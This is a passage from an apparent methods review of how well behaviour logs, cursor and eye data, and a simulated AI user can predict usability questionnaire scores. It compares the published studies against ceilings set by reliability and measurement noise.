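corrected r = r(P, X) / √(reliability of rating × reliability of proxy)

Logged behaviour is noisy too. The music service Deezer counts skipping a song, usually within the first 30 seconds, as a negative reaction. Deezer's *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) describes such feedback as noisy and notes that people replay songs far more than they rewatch films or reread books. Repeated plays give researchers several reactions from one listener to the same song, much as a retest gives them several answers from one respondent.

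The two versions of the correction estimate different things. Suppose a proxy with a reliability of 0.60 correlates at 0.50 with a rating whose reliability is 0.70. Correcting for the rating's unreliability alone gives 0.60, an estimate of how well the proxy tracks true opinions. Correcting for both gives 0.77, an estimate of how strongly opinion and behaviour would be related if both were measured without error. The second figure may interest a psychologist, but a company has to work with the log it has, so 0.77 overstates how well it can predict opinions.

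The correction can also produce impossible results. In Schrepp's samples of 20 people, alpha ranged from 0.28 to 0.95. If a proxy had a correlation of 0.60 with the ratings, correcting it with the highest alpha would give 0.62, and correcting it with the lowest would give 1.13. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong or the errors must violate the theory's assumptions. Rounding the result down to 1 and reporting a perfect proxy would hide the problem. An equally bad estimate of reliability can also produce a plausible value, such as 0.85, which makes the error harder to notice.

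The correction also raises the correlation more when the questionnaire is less reliable, so a corrected correlation means little unless the uncorrected one and the reliability appear beside it. Petersen's chapter suggests a sensible use for the correction early in a research project. If a relationship looks promising after correction, it may be worth building a more reliable measure and testing the relationship again.

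### When the log shares the questionnaire's error

The derivation set cov(P, e) to zero. Whether that is reasonable depends on what counts as error, so it helps to split a SUS score into three parts:

score = lasting opinion + session part + item noise

The lasting opinion is what Ana thinks of the booking site from one week to the next. The session part shifts all her answers on one occasion, for example because she slept badly or had a slow connection. Item noise affects single answers, such as when she misreads a statement.

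Alpha counts variance specific to one session as true score, while a retest counts it as error. Suppose 70% of the variance in SUS scores is lasting opinion, 21% is specific to the session and 9% is item noise. Alpha would then be 0.91 and the retest reliability 0.70. These shares are invented, but 0.91 is the usual alpha for the SUS, and 0.70 is the minimum that health researchers set for retest reliability.

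The two reliabilities give two ceilings, 0.95 and 0.84. A log of the session that Ana is rating may well contain traces of the session part. If she is tired, she may click more slowly and also answer more harshly. If the connection is slow, the log will show long waits. A proxy built from that log can therefore exceed 0.84 without a mistake in the analysis, though it should not exceed 0.95. If it reached 0.90, Spearman's correction with the retest reliability would divide 0.90 by 0.84 and give about 1.1, an impossible correlation that would not be due to a small sample.

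A log from another day can't contain today's session part, so its highest possible correlation is 0.84. The next table gives the highest possible correlations for three kinds of proxy built from today's log, assuming that one day's session part is unrelated to the next day's.

| What the proxy captures | With today's score | With a score from another day |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting opinion only | 0.84 | 0.84 |
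| Lasting opinion and session part | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Session part only | 0.46 | 0 |

The proxy that best predicts today's score is worse than the first proxy at predicting the score on another day, because today's mood doesn't help predict that score. A proxy that contains no information about the person's lasting opinion could still have a correlation of up to 0.46 with today's score. A researcher can check for this by asking some participants to rate the product again a few weeks later and correlating the original proxy with the new ratings. A large drop in the correlation would mean that the proxy mostly reflected the circumstances of the first session, or that people had changed their minds in the meantime.

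The appropriate limit depends on what the proxy is for. Alpha gives the better limit for finding sessions that went badly, because the part of the rating specific to the session is then worth predicting. A team that wants to know which customers are unhappy with the product should take the limit from a retest instead.

If opinions change between the two occasions, a retest underestimates the ceiling. Petersen's chapter shows that the correlation between the two sets of scores is the reliability multiplied by the correlation between the true scores on the two occasions. If the reliability is 0.85 and the true scores correlate at 0.90, the two sets of scores correlate at 0.77, and the ceiling appears to be 0.87 instead of 0.92. Petersen's chapter gives two weeks as the typical interval between the two occasions, while *The Reliability of Measurement*, another textbook chapter, cites a recommendation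 of at least three months. Three months is a long time for software, which may have been updated several times by then.

Even the limit based on alpha can fail if the log covers the questionnaire itself. If the log shows that a respondent finished the form in six seconds, a program can learn to predict 50, the score for ticking one column throughout, and will often be right. That raises its correlation with the observed scores and lowers its RMSE, but the program has detected careless answering, which gives no information about the software. Researchers can prevent this by ending the log before the questionnaire begins. That won't remove every shared error, because a person who hurries through the form may also have hurried through the tasks.

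### Why the ceiling changes with the sample

The highest possible correlation depends on how much users disagree about a product, because reliability does. Suppose another class has the same SEM as Torres Molina's students, 4.54 points, but agrees more about the platform, so that its scores have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 15.14. Its reliability is 1 − 4.54²/10², or 0.79, compared with 0.91 for Torres Molina's students. The highest possible correlation drops from 0.95 to 0.89, but the lowest possible RMSE is still 4.54 because the answers are no noisier.

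Statisticians call this restriction of range. Petersen warns that it weakens correlations as well as reliability estimates, and that it can occur when many scores cluster near the top or bottom of a scale, as the Swedish parents' scores did.

Reporting a proxy's R² as a share of the highest possible R² doesn't make groups comparable. A proxy with an RMSE of 8 points in both classes would have an R² of 0.72 among Torres Molina's students and 0.36 in the class that agrees more. Divided by the reliabilities, these become 79% and 45% of the maximum, so the proxy looks much worse in the second class even though its error is the same size. Comparing studies therefore requires the RMSE, the SEM and the standard deviation of the scores, since a correlation alone could be high because the proxy is good or because the users disagreed strongly.

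### The magic barrier in recommender systems

Researchers who build recommender systems, which suggest films or products, have studied the same limit under another name. By the early 2000s, many were finding that their newest systems' predictions of film ratings were off by an average of about 0.73 points on a five-point scale, and that older systems did about as well after careful tuning. *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (Herlocker et al., 2004) suggested that the field might be approaching a "magic barrier" created by natural variability in people's ratings.

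*Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior* (Said and Bellogín, 2018) derives the barrier from the model used above, in which each rating is an expected rating plus an error. The amount of error may differ for every combination of person and film. The barrier is the square root of the average error variance. It is the lowest possible RMSE and the counterpart of the SEM. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate the same things again. On the German film site Moviepilot, 306 users gave 6,299 second ratings to films they had already rated.

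The barrier is easy to miscalculate when there are only two ratings of each film. The difference between two ratings contains two errors, so the error variance is half the average squared difference. For Ben, Carla, Dan and Eva, the average squared difference is 50, so the error variance is 25 and the correct barrier is its square root, 5. The procedure in Said and Bellogín's paper measures each rating's distance from the average of the pair, which is equivalent to using a quarter of the squared difference, and would give 3.5. The formula in *The Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, by Bellogín, Said and de Vries, uses the whole squared difference and would give 7.1. This twofold difference is enough to change whether a program appears to have any room for improvement.

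Having people rate the same item more times gives a better estimate of the error in their ratings. In *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, Jasberg and Sizov (2017) had 67 people rate five film and television trailers five times each, with other trailers mixed in to make the earlier ratings harder to remember. About a third of participants rated consistently, and roughly half moved between two answers. They estimated the barrier, the lowest prediction error possible given this inconsistency, at about 0.73 stars on a five-star scale.

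That figure comes from the 213 combinations of person and trailer in which the rating changed at least once. In the other 122, the person gave the same rating all five times. Counting those as having no error lowers the barrier to about 0.58. The variances were also calculated by dividing by five, the number of ratings, instead of by four, as an unbiased estimate requires. This makes the barrier too low, but by a smaller amount. With both adjustments, the barrier is about 0.65.

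Jasberg and Sizov then used their participants' inconsistency to estimate a barrier of 0.669 stars for the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict Netflix subscribers' film ratings. The winning entry had an RMSE of 0.857 stars. Squaring both figures suggests that about 61% of the winner's squared error was noise in the ratings and 39% was opinion that the winner failed to predict. This split assumes that Netflix subscribers were as inconsistent as 67 crowdworkers watching trailers, which nobody could check because the Netflix data contained no repeated ratings.

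The study also shows that the barrier is uncertain in a small test, because even a perfect proxy's RMSE varies with the size of the errors in each set of answers. If everyone has the same SEM and errors follow a bell curve, Jasberg and Sizov's formula gives this variation a standard deviation of SEM/√(2N), where N is the number of ratings. For 70 SUS scores and an SEM of 4.54, that is 0.38 points. A perfect proxy would usually have an RMSE between about 3.8 and 5.3, so an RMSE slightly below 4.54 would not prove that a proxy had shared the questionnaire's errors. Two proxies close to the barrier could also change rank if the same people answered again.

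Most people in the trailer experiment were slightly inconsistent and a few were very inconsistent, so a single barrier for everyone averages consistent and erratic raters. Bellogín and colleagues tried to identify the erratic raters without asking for second ratings. They measured how much each person's ratings varied among films of the same kind. On Moviepilot's scale from 0 to 100, a recommender's RMSE was 20.1 for the more consistent half of users and 26.3 for the other half.

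Noise probably doesn't explain all of that gap. People whose ratings vary little are easier to predict regardless of noise, because guessing their average already comes close. The standard deviation of a person's ratings, which uses no information about the films, predicted inconsistency almost as well (correlation −0.43) as the best measure that grouped films by kind (−0.46).

### The noise ceiling in neuroscience

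Neuroscientists face the same limit when they try to predict brain activity. In functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a scanner records responses in thousands of small volumes of brain tissue called voxels, and the same sound or picture never produces exactly the same response twice. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) defines a voxel's noise ceiling as the square root of the true variance divided by the observed variance. That ratio of variances is the reliability, calculated across sounds or pictures instead of respondents, so the ceiling is again √reliability.

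Researchers can estimate the ceiling by splitting the repetitions into two halves and correlating the responses. Each half contains less data than the whole, so they adjust the correlation r to 2r/(1 + r) before taking the square root. If the halves correlate at 0.6, the reliability of the full data is 0.75 and the ceiling is 0.87. Such calculations are now routine. For example, *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* estimates ceilings from three responses to every image.

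Measurements from brain scans also vary between sessions. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues recorded brain responses to 168 sounds in 24 runs over two days. They warn that researchers who ignore the variation between runs or sessions will underestimate the noise and set the ceiling too high. Similarly, a proxy's limit calculated from alpha will be too high when the aim is to predict lasting opinions.

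Their definition also assumes unlimited training data. A real program has to learn its rule from a limited number of noisy examples, so its results will fall short of the ceiling even if the log contains everything it needs. Gell and colleagues measured this effect in programs that predict people's test results from brain scans. They took measures with a reliability of about 0.9, added random noise to make them less reliable, and retrained and retested the programs. For a score summarising overall cognitive ability, measured in 550 people, R² fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as reliability dropped to about 0.6.

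The ceiling formula predicts a smaller loss. If the program's rule had stayed the same, R² would have fallen in proportion to reliability, to about 0.15. The gap is similar for grip strength, where R² was 0.10 and the formula gives 0.12. The actual losses are probably larger because noise both makes the test scores harder to match and makes the training scores less informative, so the program learns a worse rule.

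The results also became erratic. When the reliability of grip strength was 0.46, R² ranged from −0.01 to 0.12 across 100 data sets that differed only in their random noise. Depending on the data set, a researcher could have concluded that brain scans contain no information about grip strength or that they contain a fair amount.

More data can make up for some of the noise, but a lot more is needed. Gell and colleagues also predicted people's ages from scans after adding noise to the recorded ages. Training on 652 people at a reliability of 0.81 gave an average R² of 0.15. At a reliability of 0.49, training on about 4,450 people gave 0.14. Studies that predict SUS scores have used far less data, with 31 questionnaires in Amrehn and colleagues' study and 70 in Torres Molina's.

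## How well logs have predicted usability questionnaires

The SUS has a reliability of 0.91, so a perfect proxy for it would have an R² of 0.91. Published predictors fall far short of that. The clearest test on people whose ratings the program had not seen used Torres Molina's 70 Moodle users and gave an R² of about 0.23. Other studies report correlations within a single group or the share of users sorted into the right category, and some of those figures make the predictions look more accurate than they are.

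### Task times and the students' own work

Torres Molina excluded 18 of the 88 students who logged in to the Moodle course, most for going over the 40-minute limit, logging in more than once, or both. Some of them may have been the students who struggled most, so excluding them may have removed variation that a log could have recorded. The remaining 70 gave SUS scores from 27.5 to 100, with an average of 73.1.

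The thesis compares three sets of features. The first contains the time and the number of logged events for each of the three tasks. The second drops the event counts and adds the quiz grade, the number of words in the forum post, and the size and type of the uploaded file. The third combines all ten features. Torres Molina fitted four kinds of model to each set: linear regression (a weighted sum), a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions), a random forest (the average of many such trees) and a neural network.

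Before fitting, Torres Molina rescaled the SUS scores so that the lowest, 27.5, became 0 and the highest, 100, became 1. One unit on the new scale is therefore 72.5 SUS points. The best program, a random forest with the second set of features, had an RMSE of 0.1833. The thesis leaves the error in those units, but the conversion is simple:

0.1833 × 72.5 = 13.3 SUS points

R² needs the variance of the scores on the same scale, which is (15.14/72.5)², or 0.0436. The program's mean squared error was 0.0337, so

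R² = 1 − 0.0337/0.0436 = 0.23

Predicting the average score for every student would give an RMSE of about 15.1 points, while a perfect proxy would have an RMSE of about 4.5 if the questionnaire's reliability is 0.91. The program reduced the error by 1.8 points, about a sixth of the 10.6-point reduction a perfect proxy would achieve. If its errors follow a bell curve, a student with a predicted score of 73 could plausibly have given any score from 47 to 99.

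The share of the remaining error that comes from the questionnaire depends on its reliability in this group, which the thesis does not report. The next table splits the variance in the students' scores under three assumed reliabilities. The middle value, 0.84, is what the reliability would be if these students' answers contained as much error as those in the large pooled data sets.

| Assumed reliability | Predicted by the program | Noise in the questionnaire | Stable opinion missed | Typical distance from true scores |
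|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 23% | 9% | 68% | 12.5 points |
| 0.84 | 23% | 16% | 61% | 11.9 points |
| 0.70 | 23% | 30% | 47% | 10.4 points |

Even in the last row, the stable differences in opinion that the program failed to predict were larger than the noise. For noise to explain all of the remaining error, the reliability would have to be 0.23, far below any alpha in Lewis's review. The questionnaire's unreliability is therefore a poor explanation for this result. Either the seven features lacked most of the information that separated satisfied students from dissatisfied ones, or the program failed to find it.

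The 0.23 is itself probably too high, because it is the best of twelve results. Converting the thesis's other errors in the same way gives these values of R²:

| Program | Times and event counts | Times and students' work | All ten features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | −0.32 | 0.05 | −0.37 |
| Decision tree | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Random forest | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Neural network | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

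Averaged over all twelve, the squared error is only about 1% lower than the error from guessing the average. Two of the linear regressions did much worse than guessing the average, as happens when a program learns coincidences in its training data and applies them to new people. The random forest did best with every set of features, which is some evidence of a real signal.

Before producing those twelve results, Torres Molina also searched for the best settings for each program, such as the number of trees in a forest. The settings listed in the thesis allow 398 combinations for each set of features, or nearly 1,200 in all. If the search and the final test use the same 70 students, some of the winner's advantage will be luck, and Torres Molina mentions no other students for testing the winner.

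Three-fold validation also adds uncertainty. Each program was trained on about 47 students and tested on 23 or 24 others, so one unusual student can greatly affect the results. At least one student gave a SUS score of 27.5, which is 45.6 points below the average. That score alone accounts for about 13% of the total squared error from predicting the average for everyone. A program's R² could change noticeably depending on whether it happened to predict a low score for that student.

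An easy check would be to shuffle the 70 SUS scores among the students, which removes any real link with the log, and then repeat the whole search. Doing this a few hundred times would show how often chance alone produces an R² as high as 0.23.

Adding the event counts to the seven features lowered the random forest's R² from 0.23 to 0.17, so the counts seem to have been useless or worse. Torres Molina concludes that clicks are a poor choice for predicting the SUS, but that may be true only of tightly scripted tasks. Every student had to go through the same pages of the same quiz, so the number of logged events varied too little (mean 10.0, standard deviation 1.4) to explain why their opinions differed.

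Torres Molina also predicted three ratings from UseLearn, a questionnaire about e-learning systems. The best program for predicting the consistency ratings had an R² of about 0.13, while no program did noticeably better than guessing the average for error prevention or course management. Torres Molina judged consistency the hardest to predict because it had the largest scaled errors, but the consistency ratings also varied the most after scaling.

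### Whether people finished the task

Time and event counts may be weak signals of satisfaction when nearly everyone succeeds, and a harder task should make the logs more informative. In *Exploring user satisfaction for e-learning systems via usage-based metrics*, Harrati, Bouchrika and colleagues (2016) asked 50 university lecturers to log in to Moodle and upload a PDF to a course, with no help beyond a web address and login details. A script in the browser recorded their typing, clicks and cursor movements. Only five lecturers completed the last step.

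The lecturers nevertheless gave Moodle an average SUS score of 69.3, close to the general average of 68. None of the four measures that Harrati and colleagues computed had more than a weak correlation with individual scores:

| Measure from the log | Correlation with SUS | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task completed | 0.257 | 6.6% |
| Mouse clicks | −0.227 | 5.2% |
| Time taken | 0.036 | 0.1% |
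| Distance the cursor travelled | −0.024 | 0.1% |

With 50 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.28 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none of these does. Average task completion and average SUS score are just as loosely related across age groups. Lecturers aged 25 to 29 and those aged 40 to 49 both completed about 42% of the task, but their average SUS scores were 74.7 and 59.8 respectively.

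Harrati and colleagues did not build a predictor, but they published the correlations among all the measures, from which we can calculate how well the best weighted sum of the four would have fitted the 50 lecturers' questionnaire scores. Its R² would have been 0.17, or 0.10 after the standard adjustment for using four features on 50 people, and it would probably do worse still on new lecturers. Time, clicks and cursor distance correlate with one another at 0.75 to 0.86, so they largely repeat the same information.

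Noise in the questionnaire is a more plausible explanation for the weak correlation here than in Torres Molina's study. Harrati and colleagues describe their coefficient alpha of 0.458 as strong reliability, but it is about half the usual value for the SUS and implies an average correlation between statements of only 0.08. If 0.458 is right, the SEM was 10.9 points, and even a perfect proxy would have had a correlation of just 0.68 with the scores. Correcting the completion rate's correlation for this noise raises it from 0.26 to 0.38, which is still modest.

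Harrati and colleagues conclude that the SUS alone is not enough to capture lecturers' acceptance and satisfaction, because lecturers who failed the task still gave the system good scores. But users' opinion of a system is separate from their success with it, and these lecturers may well have liked the system even though they could not upload a file to it.

Harrati and colleagues also report an analysis of variance on completion rates and SUS scores with F(1, 98) = 32.44, which would normally indicate a strong effect but probably does not contradict the weak correlations here. With 50 lecturers, a test of whether the two measures are related would have 48 error degrees of freedom. The reported 98 suggests that the test treated the 50 completion rates and the 50 SUS scores as two groups and compared their averages, which were 45 and 69. The difference between those averages does not show whether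 lecturers who completed more of the task were more satisfied.

*Combining Subjective Perceptions and Objective Behavioral Metrics* (Momand, Mongkolnam and colleagues, 2026), the newest study of this kind, reports a much stronger relationship. Fifty people caring for older relatives or friends used a "digital twin" system, which keeps a virtual model of an older person's health, and then completed the SUS. The researchers combined logged measures, including task completion, time, errors and abandoned tasks, into one engagement score, which correlated at 0.626 with the SUS.

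Momand and colleagues also report that the engagement score predicted usability with an R² of 0.392. This is the same finding as the correlation of 0.626, squared. The regression was fitted to the 50 caregivers and not tested on anyone else, so the R² describes only that group. Fitting a regression with a single feature exaggerates its accuracy only slightly. The bigger risk is that the correlation would be too high if the weights in the engagement score were chosen after looking at the SUS scores.

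The estimate is also imprecise because the sample had only 50 people. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.626 runs from about 0.42 to 0.77, so R² could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.59. A correlation based only on the caregivers' rank order was lower, at 0.552, possibly because a few people with extreme scores raised the first figure. This is plausible because the caregivers completed 94% of their tasks and gave the system an average score of 80, so few of them both struggled with it and disliked it.

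Still, the low end of the interval is about as good as Torres Molina's best model, so an engagement score that combines completion, errors and abandonment is worth testing properly. The obvious test is to fix the scoring formula, collect SUS scores from 50 or 100 new caregivers and calculate the RMSE without refitting anything.

### Logs of everyday use

The three studies described so far gave participants tasks and questioned them soon afterwards. A company usually has a long record of ordinary use and an occasional survey answer instead. El Assal (2018), in *Predicting user loyalty in an education support web application*, used such data from Somtoday, a Dutch school administration system. The data included 1,085 survey responses from teachers, with an average of 1,408 relevant log entries per response.

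The survey was the Net Promoter Score, which asks how likely someone is to recommend a product, from 0 to 10. People who answer 9 or 10 count as promoters, 7 or 8 as passives, and 6 or below as detractors. El Assal extracted features about the amount of use and about repetitive sequences of actions, added profile data such as the teacher's school, and tried many combinations of program, settings and data preparation. The best results hardly differed from always giving the most common answer:

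| What the program predicted | Best program | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 10, average size of the miss | 1.727 | 1.733 |
| Exact score, share correct | 27.92% | 27.63% |
| Promoter, passive or detractor, share correct | 54.30% | 44.07% |

In the second row, the best program's advantage is about three more correct answers in 1,085. El Assal concludes that the data have practically no predictive value.

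The third row fits that conclusion less well. An advantage of ten percentage points would mean about 111 more correct answers, which is not negligible. But a program that could tell detractors from promoters should also have predicted the scores themselves more closely, and none did. Some of the advantage may come from choosing the best of many programs, and some from the profile data, since teachers at the same school may share an opinion of the system without using it in similar ways. A test on schools left out of the training data would separate these explanations.

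El Assal had about 15 times as many ratings as Torres Molina, so a small sample cannot explain the failure. The choice of target may explain part of it, because recommending a product differs from finding it easy to use, and a single question is usually noisier than ten. But the R² of a good proxy would fall to zero only if the answers were pure noise. El Assal's features mostly described how much and how repetitively teachers used the system, and they contained almost no information about how teachers would answer.

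### Cursor and eye movements

Moodle's database and Somtoday's logs record what people did on a page but not how they moved the cursor while deciding. Finer recordings might contain more information, and Speicher and colleagues' WaPPU tool ("Was that Page Pleasant to Use?") was an early attempt to find out. It uses INUIT, a questionnaire designed to go with cursor data, instead of the SUS. The seven INUIT items cover informativeness, understandability, confusion, distraction, readability, information density and accessibility. Each item scores −1, 0 or +1, where +1 is always the favourable answer, so the total runs from −7 to +7.

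Visitors to a search engine had to find a birthday present for under 50 euros and rate each results page before leaving it. The 81 participants produced 198 sets of ratings and cursor data, because many searched more than once. For the prediction test, Speicher and colleagues used the largest group of participants who had similar screens and no experience with the search engine. They trained a random forest for each INUIT item on 47 visits to the old page and tested it on 42 visits to the redesigned page.

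Speicher and colleagues report an F-measure for each questionnaire item. For each possible answer, it combines precision (the share of the program's predictions of that answer that were right) with recall (the share of real cases it found), and a perfect score is 1. Distraction was the best-predicted item, at 0.518, and readability the worst, at 0.296. They call the models' quality reasonably good.

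Whether 0.518 is good depends on what guessing would achieve. The published average and standard deviation for distraction on the new page imply that 29 of the 42 ratings were favourable, 10 neutral and 3 unfavourable, so always predicting "favourable" would be right 69% of the time. That guess scores 0.56, more than the trained program, if the F-measure is averaged over the three answers in proportion to how common they are, but only 0.27 if it is a plain average. The paper does not specify which average it used, so the program may have done much better than a constant guess or slightly worse.

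WaPPU did detect that first-time visitors with this screen size preferred the redesigned page, with an average total of 2.45 against 1.38 for the old one. Because that finding came from the visitors' own answers on both pages, it is evidence that INUIT can register a redesign, but it doesn't show whether predictions from cursor behaviour could have done so.

The paper also lists 16 rules of thumb for search pages, such as that less confusion goes with slower sideways cursor movement over the search box (a correlation of −0.49). WaPPU computes 67 numbers for each visit to this page, which with seven INUIT items makes 469 possible correlations. If none of them were real, about 23 would still pass a 5% test. *Was That Webpage Pleasant to Use?* (2013), an earlier study by the same researchers, found that only five of 46 notable correlations recurred across sets of news pages, so such rules may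 not hold on a new site.

In *Digital Biomarkers of Usability*, Ford (2025) looked for more robust measures than a long list of cursor statistics, running three experiments on eye and mouse movements. In the second, the distance the mouse travelled and its average speed predicted mental workload and satisfaction with a task across different websites. The third compared eye and mouse measures in more natural conditions. Mouse distance best predicted satisfaction just after a task, but the number of fixations (times the eyes came to rest on something) best predicted ratings of the whole system at the end.

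This distinction may help explain why cursor distance had no correlation with the SUS among Harrati and colleagues' lecturers, since the SUS rates the whole system, and Ford found eye movements more useful for predicting that kind of rating. Ford's finding also makes it harder to replace the SUS with ordinary logs, because counting fixations requires an eye tracker, which most users don't have. Ranking the signals doesn't show how large the prediction errors are, so even the best signal can still be a weak predictor.

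Wilson, Valacich and Jenkins (2024), in *Behaviorally Measuring Usability by Analyzing Users' Mouse Movement Efficiency*, start from the theory that irrelevant elements on a badly designed page compete for attention with the one the user needs, and that this interference makes mouse movements less efficient. In their first study, they created such interference and used eye tracking to check the theory. In the second, they made a website harder to use and found similar signs in the mouse movements of two populations.

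The other two studies tested the measure on commercial software. In one, Wilson and colleagues ranked the components of a web application by mouse efficiency and compared that ranking with one based on users' ease-of-use ratings. In the other, they worked with a large software vendor and did the same for three products, using a standard industry measure of usability. They conclude that mouse efficiency can help identify which parts of a system are harder to use.

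Ranking components is easier than predicting one person's rating. People differ in how they use a mouse and how generously they rate, and these differences can hide the software's effect on any one person. Averaging over many users evens these differences out. A measure that is nearly useless for individuals can therefore still rank ten components correctly, so a correct ranking is no evidence that the measure can predict one person's rating.

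### The results on one scale

Only three of these studies give enough information to compare a prediction of SUS scores with the reliability ceiling. The table below gives RMSE as a share of the standard deviation of the scores, because Momand and colleagues' abstract doesn't include the standard deviation needed to convert it to points. The values for a repeated questionnaire and a perfect proxy assume a reliability of 0.91.

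| Prediction | People | R² | RMSE / SD | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the average | – | 0 | 1.00 | – |
| Harrati and colleagues, completion only | 50 | 0.07 | 0.97 | the same people |
| Harrati and colleagues, all four measures | 50 | 0.17 | 0.91 | the same people |
| Torres Molina, best of twelve | 70 | 0.23 | 0.88 | held-out students |
| Momand and colleagues, engagement score | 50 | 0.39 | 0.78 | the same people |
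| Asking the same people again | – | 0.82 | 0.42 | – |
| Perfect proxy | – | 0.91 | 0.30 | – |

The RMSE column is less encouraging than the R² column. An R² of 0.39 reduces the typical error by only 22%, though it may seem a good part of the way to 0.91. If the caregivers' scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the engagement score would have an RMSE of 11.7 points, compared with 6.4 for a second questionnaire.

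If the lecturers' alpha of 0.458 is accurate, the last two rows do not apply to them. A perfect proxy would have an R² of only 0.46, and predicting their scores from a second round of the same questionnaire would do slightly worse than guessing the average. The four measures together would reach a little over a third of the maximum R², at least on the lecturers used to fit them.

Results also overstate accuracy when a rule is tested on the people whose data were used to fit it, because the rule partly fits noise. If four features are unrelated to the ratings of 50 people, the best weighted sum will still have an average R² of 4/49, or 0.08. With ten features and 70 people, the average will be 10/69, or 0.14. With enough features, the rule can exceed the reliability ceiling by fitting the measurement errors in those people's ratings. The ceiling applies to predictions for people whose ratings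 were not used to fit the rule.

The F-measures from WaPPU and the percentages from El Assal are not comparable with R² values, and converting them would require the individual predictions. They depend on the category boundaries and on how many people fall into each category. El Assal's best program was right 28% of the time with eleven categories and 54% with three, using the same teachers and logs. Both measures also ignore the size of an error. With three categories, predicting a 6 for a teacher who answered 7 counts as wrong, while predicting a 0 for a teacher who answered 6 counts as correct.

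Amrehn and colleagues' average error of 8.9% is missing because their random split did not test the program on new people.

Every study that could be placed on the scale tested one product in a single session with between 50 and 70 participants, and none reports retesting its questionnaire. The position of the log-based proxies on the scale is therefore uncertain, but they fall so far below the limit set by the questionnaire's reliability that better estimates of reliability would not close the gap.

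### Finding problems and simulating users

Predicting a questionnaire score is a small part of the effort to automate usability testing. *Systematic Literature Review of Automation and Artificial Intelligence in Usability Issue Detection* (Kuric, Demcak and colleagues, 2025) covers 155 publications, most from 2014 to 2024, about finding specific problems, such as a form that users can't work out how to submit. A design team can act on a list of problems more easily than on a predicted score.

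The programs in that work learn from problems that experts have marked, so they are limited by disagreement among experts rather than by the reliability of the SUS. Torres Molina describes a study by Souza Santos and colleagues in which usability experts watched recordings of 14 people on three social networks. The experts' annotations differed, and the researchers chose one main annotator, so a program trained that way can at best reproduce one expert's judgement.

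*Avenir-UX* uses an AI agent as a simulated user instead of logs from real people. The agent looks at screenshots of a website, clicks through a task while describing its reasoning, rates the ease of each step from 1 to 7, and then fills in the SUS.

The developers had the agent check whether a campsite in an Alaskan national park was available for four people on Recreation.gov, the US government's booking site. It found the right page easily but struggled to choose a date and set the group size, and rated several of those steps 1 out of 7. It gave the site a SUS score of 55.0, equivalent to a school grade of D.

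A developer can check the agent's complaints about unresponsive controls by clicking on the same controls, so the complaints could be useful even if the score is wrong. The score is harder to check because the case study contains no human ratings, and without them there is no error or correlation to compare with the ceiling. The developers cite an earlier benchmark in which AI models judged 30 interfaces moderately well overall but had trouble judging ease of use, which is what the SUS measures.

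A single simulated user with a general profile also can't reproduce the differences between people's scores. Torres Molina's students all used the same course, and their scores ranged from 27.5 to 100. One agent's score could at most match their average. For Recreation.gov, having 20 people attempt the same booking would estimate the human average to within about 7 points, assuming a standard deviation of 15. That would show whether a score of 55 is plausible for this site, but showing that the agent's scores rise and fall with people's would require the same comparison on many sites.

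## Why behaviour reveals only part of a rating

Measurement error explains little of the gap between log-based predictions and SUS scores, so most of the gap must come from things that affect a rating without leaving a usable sign in the log. Task times, errors and completion are the natural measures to examine first, because usability tests have recorded them alongside satisfaction for decades.

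### Performance and satisfaction

In *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, Hornbæk and Law (2007) requested the raw data behind 386 research papers and obtained usable data from 73 studies. They correlated satisfaction with effectiveness (mostly error rates and task completion) and with efficiency (mostly task time), setting the signs so that higher was always better. Efficiency correlated with satisfaction at 0.196 and effectiveness at 0.164, so they account for only about 4% and 3% of the variance in satisfaction, respectively.

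The relationship was weak but consistent, with a positive correlation in more than 80% of the studies, and it was no weaker for complex tasks. Noise in the ratings can't explain why it was so weak. Questionnaires that researchers wrote for their own studies had an average alpha of 0.736, and correcting the correlation of 0.164 for that unreliability raises it only to 0.19. For noise alone to reduce a perfect correlation to 0.2, the ratings would need a reliability of 0.04.

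Most people in those studies rated their satisfaction only once or twice. Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, examined ratings given after each task separately from those given at the end of the test. Their data came from 90 usability tests with 2,286 users of products such as printers, accounting software and websites.

| Correlation of satisfaction with | After each task, all methods | After each task, user averages | After the whole test, user averages |
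|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Time | −0.47 | −0.43 | −0.25 |
| Errors | −0.44 | −0.45 | −0.16 |

The "all methods" column averages seven ways of calculating the correlation, some of which compare tasks instead of people. The other two columns use each user's average over the tasks, so they make the fairer comparison. In those columns, performance correlates about 1.7 to 2.8 times as strongly with ratings of the tasks as with ratings of the whole system.

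Sauro and Lewis doubt that unreliable questionnaires caused the drop, because the end-of-test questionnaires had an average alpha of 0.85. Correcting the correlation of 0.24 for that reliability raises it only to 0.26. They suspect that answers to the final questions also reflect things outside the test, such as past use, the brand and customer support. On the SUS, people rate whether they would like to use the system often, while after a task they may rate only whether it took too long. The two kinds of rating correlate at 0.64, so they only partly overlap.

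Some later studies found closer agreement. Kortum and Peres report "reasonably strong" correlations between SUS scores and task success, both for individuals and for whole systems. In one of their two studies, they controlled how much success people could achieve, which probably made success vary more than in an ordinary test and so strengthened the correlation. *Exploring usage-based and usability metrics for user experience for sustainable e-learning systems* (2024) reports that scores on short questionnaires correlated highly with completion, time and clicks among 64 teachers, whereas Harrati and colleagues found almost no correlation among their lecturers. *Shaking the usability tree* describes the relationships in comparative studies as unstable and weak.

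Small samples add to the instability. *Measuring eye-tracking accuracy and its impact on usability in apple vision pro* (2024) reports a correlation of only 0.10 between tracking error and SUS scores, even though people operate the headset partly by looking at things. The published p-value implies about 26 participants, and with so few, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.30 to 0.47.

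### Why averages agree more closely

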